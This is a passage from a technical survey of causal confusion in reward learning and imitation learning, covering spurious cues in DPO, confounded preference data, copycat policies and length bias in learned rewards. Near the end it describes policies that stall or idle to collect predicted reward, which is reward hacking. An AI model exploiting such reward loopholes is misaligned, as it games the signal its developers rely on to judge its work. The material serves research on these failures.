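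Other correlations are systematic because they come from how the trajectories were gathered. The Feeding data, for example, had few examples of a spoon behind the mouth, and another thousand trajectories from the same expert would have had the same gap. Hwang and colleagues tested the effect of more data with their two cubes by training a standard model on two tasks at once and increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. With the colours swapped, accuracy at judging which cube the robot should pick up rose only from 57% to 69%. In the other task, placing a cube in a bin, accuracy rose from 67% to 82% at 1,000 comparisons and then fell to 77%.

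*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyses systematic correlations in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without training a separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. The analysis assumes that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features and that differences in score are small. It identifies two ways for a cue to gain weight. The first is mean bias, where preferred responses have more of the cue on average. The second is correlation leakage, where the cue is correlated with a causal feature and takes over some of that feature's weight.

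Their formula is easiest to see with one causal feature and one cue. Scale both so that the differences within a pair have a mean square of 1. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the preferred response's average lead on the causal feature and on the cue, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two differences. The weight on the cue is then proportional to

$$\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

This expression does not depend on the number of comparisons. Moya and colleagues conclude that the weight is nonzero even with unlimited data, except in special cases.

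In one important special case, the cue's weight is zero because $\mu_s = \rho\mu_c$, meaning that the cue's lead is exactly what its correlation with the causal feature would produce. This holds if preferences depend only on the causal feature, the model measures that feature without error, and the cue rises linearly with it on average. For example, if $\mu_c = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.5$, then $\mu_s = 0.4$ and the cue gets no weight. If noise then doubles the variance of the model's measurement of the causal feature, $\rho\mu_c$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after rescaling, while $\mu_s$ stays at 0.4. The cue therefore gains a positive weight that no amount of data will remove. So a correlation between cue and quality guarantees lasting confusion only when combined with another problem, such as a noisy measurement, a missing causal feature or a model of the wrong form.

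*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a companion article to the paper, reports a neural network's accuracy on pairs where the spurious correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose the better of two hotels based on price, distance to a convention centre, star rating and amenities. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The model chose correctly 92% of the time with the correlation intact, 74% with it removed and 64% with it reversed. Unlike the predictor in the worked example, this model still made substantial use of the causal features.

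Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that mean bias and leakage are both properties of the distribution that the comparisons come from. It helps to change that distribution so that the cue and the causal feature disagree in more pairs.

### When can preference data support generalisation?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask what would have to be true of the data for a reward model to predict preferences about new text. They borrow the potential-outcomes framework, which statisticians use to estimate the effects of medical treatments. Each person has a choice they would make for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data show only their choice for the pair they saw. Predicting the rest is like predicting how a patient would have done on a different drug. The analysis uses five assumptions:

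| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded label is the choice this person would make for this prompt and pair. |
| Unconfoundedness | The prompts and pairs people see are unrelated to the choices they would make. |
| Positivity | Every possible prompt and pair has some chance of appearing. |
| Latent sufficiency | A set of underlying features captures everything in the text that affects the reward. |
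| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. |

The first three are enough to give the observed preferences a causal interpretation. Positivity is hopeless for language, though, because a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The last two assumptions replace it with a weaker requirement about features. Let $L$ be 1 if the person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi$ stand for the underlying features. Then

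$$E[L(x;y,y')] = E[L \mid \phi(x),\, \phi(x,y),\, \phi(x,y')].$$

In words, the average preference for a new pair equals the average among observed pairs with the same features. The formula includes the features of the prompt $x$, even though both responses share them, because those features can change what counts as a good response. For instance, a summary should be more concise than a short story.

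Ordinary data collection violates these assumptions in at least two ways. The first is confounding, where something about the person affects both what they see and what they prefer. Chat services often ask users to judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and are also more likely to want such answers. A reward model trained on their choices might learn to reward jargon in answers to anyone's medical questions. Assigning prompts to people at random would prevent this.

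The other violation is poor coverage of the feature combinations. Work-related prompts usually get formal responses, and complete answers are rarely succinct. The Feeding data also had poor coverage.

The formula also takes the features $\phi$ as known, whereas a reward model has to learn them and can pick up spurious ones. The comparisons of red and blue boxes, for instance, don't show whether size or colour is the feature to use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that learning the features is much harder than using them, and that leaving out a causal feature also biases the result.

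### Experiments on coverage and confounding

Their first experiment tested coverage with UltraFeedback, a dataset of language model responses scored for several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of a response's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. They then built four training sets of 15,000 response pairs each, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness within a pair correlated with the difference in instruction following. They trained the reward models only on the text and the resulting labels. One test set had the same correlation as the training data. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

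| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Conflicting pairs are harder even for the model trained without any correlation, so the gap between the columns overstates the damage. The drop down each column is a better measure, and it is 6.7 points for conflicting pairs and 1.7 points for the ordinary test. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would get by training on the unaltered data.

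The explanation is that only conflicting pairs show how much each feature matters. When one response is better on both features, any positive weights predict the right choice. If the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

The share of informative pairs is 50% with no correlation, about 30% at a correlation of 0.6, and about 14% at 0.9. A training set of 15,000 pairs would contain roughly 7,500 informative pairs with no correlation but only about 2,200 at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as statistical because unlimited data would in principle solve it. This is compatible with Moya and colleagues' result if the model can recover the causal features accurately. If it can't, some error will remain however large the dataset is.

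This experiment shows that correlation makes a model learn the wrong relative weights for two features that both affect the true reward. A spurious cue is the extreme case in which one of the correct weights is zero, and the experiment doesn't test that case directly.

The second experiment tested confounding with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some people judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The two groups also wrote different kinds of prompts, such as requests for assistance in one case and attempts to provoke harmful answers in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier added synthetic labels that judge each group's responses by the other group's objective. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the prompt type matched the objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original dataset). They trained on 30,000 examples at each level and compared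 three reward models, all of which received the objective as an input during training:

- The base model takes the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The multihead model builds a single representation of the text and has a separate output for each objective.
- The adversarial model adds a second network that tries to guess the objective from that representation. Training pushes the representation to make the guess fail, which should remove information about the type of prompt.

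The test that matters asks for the mismatched judgments, such as how someone interested in helpfulness would judge responses to a provocative prompt. Accuracy on these was as follows:

| Prompt type matches objective in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

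Accuracy on matched cases moved in the opposite direction, rising for the base model from 60.9% without confounding to 64.1% with complete confounding. The model that generalised worst would therefore have scored highest on an ordinary held-out test. The adversarial model helped noticeably when as few as 10% of the training examples were mismatched. With none, it did slightly worse than the base model, because nothing in the data distinguished the prompt type from the objective.

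The experiment made the task easier for the models by giving them each person's objective, which real preference datasets rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their objectives from other information about them. They also note that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, so data from several settings might support generalisation even if some of the assumptions fail.

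## Does access to history give a learner more ways to go wrong?

History can mislead a learner in two ways. A longer record contains more features that could match the labels by chance, and it makes later inputs less likely to resemble the training data. But omitting history can also mislead a learner, because a model without access to a cause has to rely on features that correlate with it. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely in imitation learning, where adding history has made some policies much worse and others much better, depending largely on the amount of data and the way history was represented.

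### More candidates and thinner coverage

Suppose the state has ten features. A Markovian model scores a step using those ten numbers, while a model that also receives the previous 99 steps has 1,000 inputs. Those inputs form 499,500 pairs, so if the model can combine each pair in just two ways, it has about a million candidate cues.

Now take 20 comparisons in which either trajectory is equally likely to be the better one. An irrelevant candidate matches each label half the time, so its chance of matching all 20 is $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Multiplying by the number of candidates gives the expected number of perfect matches:

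| Irrelevant candidates | Expected number that match all 20 labels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.95 |

If the candidate cues were independent, a model with a million of them would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one that fits the training data perfectly but is useless on any other data.

Each extra label halves the expected number of chance matches, so ten more labels offset a thousandfold increase in candidates. With 40 labels, the expected number of chance matches among a million candidates is about one millionth. Neighbouring steps also tend to look alike, so 1,000 lagged inputs contain far fewer than 1,000 independent candidates. For simple cues, chance matches are a serious problem mainly when the labels are few or come from a small number of trajectories.

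The count grows much faster if the model has to work out which set of inputs matters. De Haan and colleagues point out that each of $n$ inputs may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible causal graphs. That is 1,024 graphs for ten inputs and about $10^{301}$ for 1,000. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so picking out one graph could take at least $n$ labels.

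The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length. If each step can look one of two ways, there are 1,024 histories of ten steps and about $10^{30}$ of 100 steps. A thousand recorded runs of 100 steps could show both versions of every step hundreds of times and still include almost none of the possible histories. A model doesn't need examples of them all if it has learned which part of the past matters. But to learn that, it needs data in which the irrelevant parts vary, and recordings of skilled behaviour tend to be alike.

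### The case for including history

Extra inputs cannot lower the best accuracy a model could reach on its training distribution, because the model could ignore them. Any harm must come from limited data, imperfect training, or a mismatch between predicting the data well and behaving well. By contrast, if a cause is missing from the inputs, no amount of data can make up for it, and the best predictor uses whatever correlates with it, as in the Feeding task when Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model.

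The missing cause is often in the past. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of a robot that lifts an object and senses that its mass is off-centre. The robot can't see this after putting the object down, but it still matters for the next grasp. A policy that receives only recent observations loses the information once the lift drops out of its window. The record of the lift is a history feature that belongs among the causal variables, like the record of the key in the treasure task.

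Whether history helps a learner depends on how much information it adds to the present input, and on whether the data let the learner separate the useful part of the history from the rest. The number of inputs alone is not enough to tell.

### When more information made imitation worse

Imitation learning copies actions instead of scoring them. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, a computer records an expert's observations and actions during a task. A network then learns to predict the expert's action from the observation, without rewards or comparisons, and serves as the policy. The expert's actions determine the next observation during training, but the policy's own actions determine it once the policy runs by itself, so a small mistake can lead to situations that the expert never encountered.

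De Haan and colleagues tested whether more information could make a policy perform worse. They trained pairs of policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations, but gave one policy in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. The tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, a small symbol drawn on the screen indicated the previous action.

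Policies trained without the previous action as an input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy trained with the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations but scored lower when it played.

In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's current action, while the two true causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. Predictive power alone therefore does not distinguish the true causes from the previous action, which helps explain the failure. De Haan and colleagues then tested the policy in the environment with different subsets of its inputs and favoured the subsets that earned more reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure identified the true causes within tens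 of runs, and performance mostly recovered. This is good evidence that the extra input had caused the failure.

Adding the previous action by hand is an artificial way to create the problem, but there was already a more natural example. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and others, who trained policies to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version received the car's past positions and the other did not:

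| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy without history did better than the policy with history on all three driving measures, but worse on the held-out test. The counts of interventions and collisions vary too much to be precise.

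### The copycat problem

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) identified a common form of this failure, which they call the copycat problem. Suppose a policy is trained on a recording of a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. If the policy always repeats the previous action, it predicts every action correctly except the switch from brake to throttle, but on a real road it would never move. Wen and colleagues expected the problem to arise when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its inputs. Two consecutive video frames are often enough to infer them.

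Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots. They gave the policies joint positions but not velocities or external forces, so a single frame left out information that the expert had used. The policies with history received two frames. To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the policy's. A lower error means the actions are easier to predict from past actions alone.

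In all six environments, the error in predicting actions was lower for the policy than for the expert. It was 0.0011 versus 0.0086 in Hopper, 0.018 versus 0.69 in Humanoid, and 0.030 versus 0.098 in HalfCheetah. In Walker2d, a two-legged robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same action and never bent. Some HalfCheetah policies never started moving. Across the environments, policies whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward.

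History still helped more than it hurt:

| Environment | One frame | Two frames | Recurrent network | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | −311 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 315 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 367 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −75 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 190 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 830 | 1336 |

Policies that saw two frames did better than policies that saw one in every environment except Humanoid, although the differences in Hopper and Humanoid are small compared with the variation between training runs. A designer who measured copying and then removed the second frame would usually have made the policy worse. The better response was to keep the history and remove the surplus information about the previous action, which Wen and colleagues did with an adversarial network. Recurrent policies compressed the past into a memory state,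 but this did not reliably filter out the shortcut, and three of them did much worse than the single-frame policies.

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe the same failure in driving from camera images in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*. When a pedestrian steps into view, the expert brakes immediately, but a copycat policy repeats its previous action and brakes late or not at all. They stress that this is not ordinary overfitting, because the policy also predicts held-out demonstrations well. Repeating the last action is a good way to predict an expert's next action in new recordings as well as old ones, so the counting argument can't explain the failure.

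More demonstrations may not help with this kind of shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a network that can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. Copying then solves the training problem exactly, and would still do so with unlimited data.

### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Some researchers reject the causal explanation of these results. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, report an objection that Spencer and colleagues raised in 2021. The objection is that De Haan's policies could observe everything that influenced the expert's action, so there was no confounder, meaning a hidden variable that affects both the input and the output. On this view, the policies failed because of distribution shift. They had not learned what to do in the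 situations that their own mistakes created.

Wen and colleagues' results offer some support. They also tested DAgger, a method in which the expert says what to do in situations the policy has reached. With 1,000 queries, the reward rose to 2170 in Walker2d and 1270 in HalfCheetah, close to the expert's. In Hopper it reached only 1120, well short of the expert's 1780.

The two explanations are compatible, however, because distribution shift makes a spurious cue harmful. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy. Enough data from the right situations should correct the policy if nothing is hidden from it, but if something is hidden, the policy can learn the wrong rule even for the situations the expert faced.

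Swamy and colleagues studied a case with a real hidden cause. Imagine a pilot trying to fly a small quadcopter in a straight line through gusts of wind that last for more than one moment. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still pushing left at the next step, so the recordings show it heading further left when it is already on the left. A learner that doesn't know about the wind may copy this. In their model, the recorded action is

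$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's rule and $u_t$ is the new disturbance at step $t$. The disturbance $u_{t-1}$ also affected the previous action, which helped to determine the current state $s_t$. It therefore creates a false link between state and action.

A small made-up example shows how large the error can be. Let $s_t$ be the craft's distance from the line, let each action be added to it, and let the pilot always steer straight back, so that $\pi_E(s_t) = -s_t$. The state then equals $u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}$. If the disturbances are independent with variance 1, a regression on unlimited data gives these rules:

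| Learned rule | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| $-s_t$ (the pilot's rule) | 2.00 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}s_t$ (fitted to the current state) | 1.50 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{3}s_t - \tfrac{1}{3}s_{t-1}$ (fitted to the current and previous states) | 1.33 |

The regression on the current state predicts the recordings better than the pilot's own rule does, but it corrects only half of each deviation. In the same wind, its deviations would have twice the variance of the pilot's. Adding the previous state improves the prediction again but moves the weight on the current state even further from the pilot's $-1$.

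But the previous state can also help correct the error, as Swamy and colleagues show by using it as an instrument, a variable that affects the input but is independent of the hidden disturbance. In a linear problem, their method divides the average product of the instrument and the action by the average product of the instrument and the current state. In the example, these averages are $-1$ and $1$, so the method recovers the pilot's rule exactly. The previous state is useful here, despite being harmful as an ordinary input, because only its use as an instrument depends on knowing where the noise came from.

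Swamy and colleagues tested two versions of the method in Lunar Lander, HalfCheetah and Ant, adding noise that lasted for two steps. Both versions matched the expert's intended actions better than behavioral cloning, and with enough data they nearly reached the expert's performance in HalfCheetah and Ant. If the noise lasts longer, the method has to use an earlier state, which is less informative about the present and makes the result less reliable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the approach to variables that the expert can observe but the learner cannot.

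### What newer robot policies change

These results made robotics researchers wary of giving policies access to history. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that the vast majority of imitation policies still use no history or only one or two frames, and attributes this to causal confusion. But most of the early evidence comes from regression policies, which output a single predicted action. Many newer robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of actions. These policies can represent several good ways to continue instead of averaging them.

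*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion policies can have the opposite of the copycat problem. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's runs by its error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 indicates copying. In three simulated tasks, regression policies scored above 1, as Wen and colleagues would have predicted. Diffusion policies scored far below 1, even though they received 16 steps of history. Their actions were roughly 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert's.

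A low ratio doesn't prove that a policy ignores its past, because random variation in its actions would also lower the ratio. The remedy that Torne and colleagues tried is stronger evidence. They trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which pushes it to keep the information that Wen and colleagues tried to remove. If too much information about past actions were the main problem, this should have made things worse.

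On four real-robot tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops of material, policies without history succeeded 15% of the time on average. Policies with plain history almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks. Predicting past actions raised the average success rate to 70%. The policies without history tended to choose the wrong object or lose count. Those with plain history fumbled their grasps, because history had hurt basic motor skills that hardly depend on memory.

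### Spurious cues or too few histories?

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, asked why policies that use history fail even when the network can extract the right information. In one simulated task, a robot has to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions change from run to run. The current image doesn't show how many buttons the robot has already pressed, so the policy has to work this out from history.

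They first varied how many future actions the policy predicted at once. With either 10 or 50 actions, a classifier could read the number of presses from the policy's internal features during new expert runs. During the policy's own runs, the classifier did 7.2 times worse with 10 actions and 2.9 times worse with 50. Predicting only 10 actions also made the policy much less successful, but barely affected a policy that received the number of presses directly. Predicting further ahead seems to discourage shortcuts that work only for the next moment.

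Next, they trained the network to report the true number of presses, the one fact it needs. Its accuracy improved on new expert runs but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs. The policy's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to infer the count from details that accompany it in expert runs, and those details became misleading once the robot made mistakes.

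Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is limited coverage of histories. The model learns spurious cues because the demonstrations include too few mistakes and recoveries to show which details to ignore. The result comes from a single simulated task, but it is strong evidence that a model trained on the correct target can still rely on the wrong cues.

Their own method, BPP, keeps only a few key moments from the past, such as the frame in which a button goes down. A vision-language model picks these out. Two runs with different fumbles but the same button presses then look almost identical to the policy, so the same demonstrations cover a much larger share of what it will encounter. On real robots, the success rates were as follows:

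| Task | Current frame only | Plain history | Plain history, also predicting past actions | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving two handfuls of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Restacking a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Plain history helped in two of the four tasks and hurt in the others, while a short selection from the same history helped in all four. Predicting past actions helped little in the drawer and marshmallow tasks. Sobol Mark and colleagues explain that a robot's arm pulls back in much the same way whether or not it has grasped anything, so its past actions don't show how far the task has progressed.

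If the coverage explanation is right, a policy with plain history should perform well given enough data, and some evidence supports this. In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with plain history worse, but with the most data it matched BPP. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, tested this more thoroughly by training nearly 200 policies with 1 to 92 frames of history and varying amounts of data.

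Longer histories did no harm when the robot only had to lift a block, even with 25 demonstrations. In a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, they reduced success with 50 demonstrations, but the loss was no longer statistically significant with 200. Neither task needed memory. A third task required the robot to push a block to the centre and later return it to the side it came from. With 24 demonstrations, most policies with long histories failed to complete the pushing. Those that did complete it usually returned the block to the correct side, which suggests that the main problem was not forgetting the side.

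Like de Haan, Agarwal and colleagues found that policies with lower error on held-out demonstrations can succeed less often. Longer histories had this effect with one common network design and the smallest dataset in the peg task. They suspect that the policies overfit and then drift into unfamiliar situations. Training a policy on a mixture of short and long histories removed most of the disadvantage. Network design also mattered a great deal, and one design from earlier studies failed at several tasks. With a better design, plain history worked well on a real marshmallow task similar to the one where Sobol Mark's policy succeeded only 25% of the time. However, the robots and set-ups differed, and each of Agarwal's results comes from a single training run.

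Other recent work found less benefit from adding data. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy task in which an agent finds out once, at a random moment, whether to go left or right. The agent needs to remember only this fact, but policies given the full history did worse as runs got longer, and adding demonstrations seemed to stop helping. In the paper's robot tasks, policies given every past frame had a 0% success rate. So more data can fix the problems with using plain history in some tasks, but the amount needed may rise quickly with the length of the history.

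Training can also make a policy depend on history that it could do without. *WorldToken* (2026) tested 50 robot policies trained with ten steps of history, and all 50 succeeded less often when given only one or two steps at test time. Part of this dependence came from the training and not from the task. One kind of policy succeeded 47% of the time when trained with a single step from the start, compared with 28% for policies trained with ten steps and then cut to one.

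### What carries over to reward models

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) discusses the reward models of Tien and colleagues alongside de Haan's policies as examples of causal confusion. The two cases are similar, but some of the mechanisms differ.

The copycat shortcut has no direct counterpart in a reward model. The shortcut works because the history reveals the previous answer, which is usually the same as the current one. The trajectories a reward model scores don't contain the labeler's previous answers. A reward model also doesn't act, so its mistakes don't change its next input as a driving policy's do. The benefit of predicting long sequences of actions doesn't transfer either, since a reward model outputs a score.

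The counting argument applies with more force to reward models. A hundred demonstrations of 100 steps each provide 10,000 recorded actions, while a hundred trajectories of the same length provide up to 4,950 pairwise comparisons. Those comparisons can at most rank the trajectories, and a ranking carries no more than about 525 bits of information. Actions within a demonstration are far from independent, so these numbers overstate the gap. Even so, a reward model usually has much less direct evidence about which parts of a long history matter than a policy trained on demonstrations does.

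Training data coverage matters at least as much. A history-dependent reward model can use history correctly on its training trajectories but incorrectly on new ones, just as the password network miscounted button presses when the robot made mistakes. Having labelers compare the current policy's trajectories as training proceeds, as Christiano and colleagues did, may help for the same reason that it helps to ask an expert about situations an imitation policy has reached.

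Imitation learning and reward modeling differ most in how unfamiliar histories arise. An imitation policy reaches them by accident, when small errors add up. When a policy is trained on a reward model, its actions determine which histories the model scores. An imitation policy might never produce an unusual sequence of events that the model overrates, but reinforcement learning rewards a policy for producing it.

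## Can the number of steps stand in for quality?

The number of steps can stand in for quality because a trajectory's score is a sum, and longer trajectories have more terms to add. A reward model can therefore learn to favour long trajectories even if it has no way of counting steps. Including a step count among the inputs creates a second problem, since the model can then give the same behaviour a higher reward when it happens later. However, some tasks do depend on time, and a model with no information about time can't learn them.

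### Length without a clock

If a Markovian model gives a trajectory of $T$ steps an average reward of $\bar r$ per step, the trajectory's total score is $T\bar r$. When the better runs in the training data also last longer, the model can predict many of the comparisons by giving every step the same small reward. For example, a reward of 0.01 per step gives a run of 1,300 steps a three-point lead over a run of 1,000. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a 95% chance that the labeler prefers the longer run. Response length can similarly stand in for quality in reward models for language models.

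In video games, the number of steps often correlates with quality because good players survive longer. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, studied the effects of this correlation in five Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings of a partly trained agent and ranked every pair by game score, which gave 66 comparisons. They hid the score and the number of lives from the images. Their method, Bayesian REX, samples many reward functions that fit the comparisons and averages their predictions. Each function is a weighted sum of 64 features computed from the four most recent frames, and none receives a step count.

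Brown and colleagues noticed that policies with higher scores also played longer, so they tested a policy that does nothing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this idle policy survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps. It scored no points, but its predicted return was 2,471.6. The best of four partly trained policies averaged 888 points but had a predicted return of only 55.8.

The next table compares the idle policy with the best of the four trained policies in each game. Dividing the predicted return by the number of steps separates the effect of length from the average reward the model predicts per step. Reward scales differ between games, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

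| Game | Steps (idle / trained) | Predicted return (idle / trained) | Predicted reward per step (idle / trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 99,994 / 2,265 | 2,471.6 / 55.8 | 0.025 / 0.025 |
| Beam Rider | 99,994 / 2,965 | 102.5 / 57.6 | 0.001 / 0.019 |
| Breakout | 7,000 / 1,021 | 41.2 / 13.9 | 0.006 / 0.014 |
| Enduro | 3,322 / 3,888 | 245.9 / 526.2 | 0.074 / 0.135 |
| Space Invaders | 504 / 848 | 18.8 / 150.5 | 0.037 / 0.177 |

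In Seaquest, the model gave almost the same reward for a step of doing nothing as for a step of good play. All four trained policies received between 0.023 and 0.025 per step, so the model ranked them almost entirely by how long they lasted. In Beam Rider and Breakout, the model correctly gave less reward for idle steps, but the idle policy lasted so long that its total reward was still higher. An idle step in Beam Rider received about a nineteenth as much reward as a step of good play, but the idle policy lasted 34 times as long. In the other two games, doing nothing doesn't prolong the game, and the model ranked the idle policy below the trained one.

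The sampled reward functions can disagree, so Brown and colleagues also reported the 5th percentile of the predicted returns as a pessimistic estimate. In Beam Rider, this was −1,557.1 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the best trained policy, so a developer would have seen a problem with the idle policy. In Seaquest, the idle policy's 5th percentile was 842.5, still 15 times the average prediction for the best trained policy. Nearly all the sampled functions made the same mistake, so the pessimistic estimate did not reveal it.

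Brown and colleagues corrected the ranking by adding one ranked recording of 3,000 idle steps to the Seaquest data. The idle policy's predicted return fell to −321.7, while the trained policies had predicted returns between 0.5 and 3.8. The original recordings had contained no long run with a score of zero, so nothing in them contradicted a reward for survival. This fix takes little work, but it depends on someone thinking of the idle policy first.

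Part of the bias may come from the method. Bayesian REX rejects any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, so that demonstration's average reward per step must be at least zero. When demonstrations differ in length, raising the reward of every step changes how their returns compare. Brown and colleagues describe the rule as simply shifting the range of the returns, but that would be true only if every demonstration had the same number of steps.

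### Do trained policies learn to stall?

Brown and colleagues wrote the idle policy by hand, so its high predicted return proves only that the learned reward had a loophole. The policies they trained on that reward in Seaquest didn't learn to exploit it. They played for about 2,200 steps and scored more than the best demonstration. Reinforcement learning usually discounts distant rewards, so the predicted rewards from surviving another 90,000 steps may have had little influence on training.

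In Beam Rider, a policy that Brown and colleagues trained on a reward from an earlier version of their method learned to stall. It repeatedly pressed left and right, which kept the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time while scoring almost no points.

They later used the finished version of the method to judge the first 2,000 steps of this policy and two others, so that differences in length could not affect the results. The stalling policy had the lowest predicted return, 28.8, and a true score of 2. A policy trained on the true score had a predicted return of 36.7 and a true score of 2,135. The policy trained on the learned reward had the highest predicted return, 68.1, but a true score of only 649. Comparing equal lengths exposed the stalling policy but did not correct the model's other mistakes.

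*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, reports a less clear-cut case. In Breakout, Brown and Niekum trained one policy on the average of the sampled reward functions and another on the most probable one. The first scored 393 points in about 3,250 steps, and the second scored 420 in about 29,800. The second policy took about nine times as long, so it probably spent much of the game keeping the ball in play without breaking bricks. Because its score was slightly higher, judging by score alone would not have revealed any fault.

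The effect of length is easiest to see in a test with human play. One of the researchers on the 2020 paper played Space Invaders in eight different ways, most of them deliberately bad, and Bayesian REX predicted the return of each recording:

| Style of play | Steps | Game score | Predicted return, whole recording | Predicted return, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,225 | 515 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
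| Hides behind a barrier, never shoots | 938 | 0 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Shoots but misses on purpose | 867 | 0 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Shoots only the aliens in two columns | 728 | 315 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Keeps moving, never shoots | 722 | 0 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 712 | 80 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Fires rapidly, never dodges | 638 | 210 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Seeks out enemy fire | 266 | 0 | 0.5 | – |

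Ranking whole recordings by predicted return gives the same order as ranking them by length, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Hiding behind a barrier gets a higher predicted return than two styles that scored hundreds of points. Over the first 600 steps, the three recordings with the highest game scores also have the highest predicted returns. The model had therefore learned something about shooting aliens, but over whole recordings, differences in length had a larger effect on its predictions.

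### When every step has a cost

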